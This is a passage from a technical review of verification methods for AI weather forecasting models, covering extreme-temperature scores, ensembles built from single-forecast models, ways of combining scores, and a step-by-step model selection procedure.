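On the twCRPS, WeatherNext2 improved on the raw ensemble by 22–24% at every threshold, while EMOS improved on it by 11–12%. EMOS nearly matched WeatherGen on the ordinary CRPS but was clearly worse on record temperatures. Recalibration therefore corrected much of the overall error in the ensemble's spread but did not close the gap in the extremes.

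The last row shows why looking only at days with records can be misleading. EMOS missed the fewest records, but its probabilities implied about 39% more records than occurred. Wessel and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found AI models worse at extremes partly because they compared a single physics-based run with AI models trained on squared error, and this training smooths out extremes (section 2).

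The choice of reference dataset mattered more for records than for ordinary weather. ECMWF's operational analysis contained 795,818 record cases and ERA5 622,799, but only 317,268 were in both. Against ERA5, both AI models had a worse Brier score for records than the physics-based ensemble at a lead time of three days. Against readings from 5,778 weather stations, the AI models again did better at that lead time, WeatherNext2 by 10% and WeatherGen by 7%. The station results make the overall conclusion fairly convincing for 2022, though ECMWF has since increased its ensemble's resolution and one year contains a limited number of independent heatwaves.

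### Ensembles from single-forecast AI models

In *On the Predictive Skill of Artificial Intelligence-based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026, first posted in November 2025), Almeida, Fernández-Torres and colleagues asked whether AI models that issue a single forecast can also predict extremes. They made 50-member ensembles from three such models, FuXi, GraphCast and SFNO, by changing the starting conditions in four ways. Two methods added random noise, and two used the model itself to find the changes that grow fastest. The test covered August 2022, when southern China had a record heatwave.

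The main measure for extremes was a skill score based on the ROC curve, which plots hits against false alarms. The score is 1 if every case with extreme heat received a higher probability than every case without it, and 0 if the probabilities are no better than random. For daily maximum temperatures above the 99th percentile in China, the best GraphCast ensemble scored about 0.94 one day ahead, and ECMWF's AIFS ENS scored 0.96. Both were significantly better than the physics-based ensemble up to six days ahead.

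The choice of model mattered much more than the method of changing the starting conditions. Across all variables worldwide, the method generally explained less than 10% of the variation in CRPS and RMSE. It had a larger effect on spread, explaining 30–50% of the variation for near-ground temperature one day ahead. A modeller with limited time should therefore choose the model first, then adjust the spread.

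This is weaker evidence on extreme heat than the study of records. It covers one month, and the ROC skill score doesn't measure calibration, since halving every probability would leave it unchanged. Almeida and colleagues also used ERA5 both to start the AI models and to score all the forecasts, which probably put the physics-based ensemble at a disadvantage.

### Combining the scores

When the three scores disagree, adding them or averaging the models' ranks is a poor way to choose a model. The weights in a weighted sum determine which model wins, but they don't reflect how much forecast errors harm any user. With equal weights, model A's raw forecasts beat model B's, 4.96 to 5.20, even though B's probabilities are better. If RMSE and MAE share the remaining weight equally, B wins once the CRPS has more than about 60%. The sum also counts similar information several times, since MAE is already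 one part of the CRPS (section 3).

Adding models that nobody would choose can also change which model has the best average rank. Model A ranks first on RMSE and MAE and second on the CRPS, for an average of 1.33, while B averages 1.67. If we add two models with RMSEs of 2.25 and 2.30 °C and the right spreads, both are worse than B on every score, but their CRPS values of 1.27 and 1.30 °C are better than A's. A drops to fourth on the CRPS and its average rises to 2.0, while B's stays at 1.67, so B wins.

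A weighted sum of scores is easiest to justify when a forecast has several known groups of users. Raeth and Ludwig note that every proper score corresponds to some cost function. If a weather service knows how many users have squared, absolute and threshold-based costs, and how much money each group has at stake, it can estimate their total cost with a weighted sum of the matching scores. The sum should use mean squared error instead of RMSE, because the square root in RMSE keeps it from adding up across days as costs do. Honest forecasts still get the best expected total, since each score in the sum is proper.

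Adding scores together can also make sense in training. The UK wind-speed study tested losses that add γ times a weighted score to an ordinary one. For the CRPS, this equals a single threshold-weighted CRPS with weight 1 + γw(x), so γ scales the extra weight given to the chosen temperatures. Average ranks are harder to defend, but they can help shorten a long list of models.

### A selection procedure

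1. **Fix the use.** Write down the decision, the places, the lead time and, if possible, the costs. Choose one main score and any threshold weights before looking at results.
2. **Divide the data.** Use separate periods for training, validation and the final test, with gaps long enough that one weather system doesn't fall into two of them. If the model will serve places without stations, keep some stations out of training too.
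3. **Make the comparison fair.** Score every model on the same cases against the same observations, and include climatology and the current forecast as references. Treat ensemble size and single-number forecasts consistently (section 7).
4. **Diagnose each model.** On the validation data, check bias, coverage and spread, both overall and in groups such as seasons or stations (section 5).
5. **Recalibrate every model in the same way.** Fit the correction on one part of the validation data and score it on another, so that a flexible correction doesn't gain an unfair advantage.
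6. **Choose by the main score.** Use the other scores to explain the result, not to outvote it. Reject a model with unacceptable coverage or tail calibration if the use depends on them. If the best models differ by no more than chance would explain, take the one that is cheaper or easier to maintain.
7. **Test once.** Run the chosen model on the held-out test data and report RMSE, MAE, the CRPS and coverage, whatever they turn out to be. The validation score of a winner is usually too good. If ten equally good models have independent chance errors of 0.02 °C in their scores, the best will look about 0.03 °C better than it is. Going back to try another model after seeing the test results would bring the same bias into the test, so a second choice needs new data.
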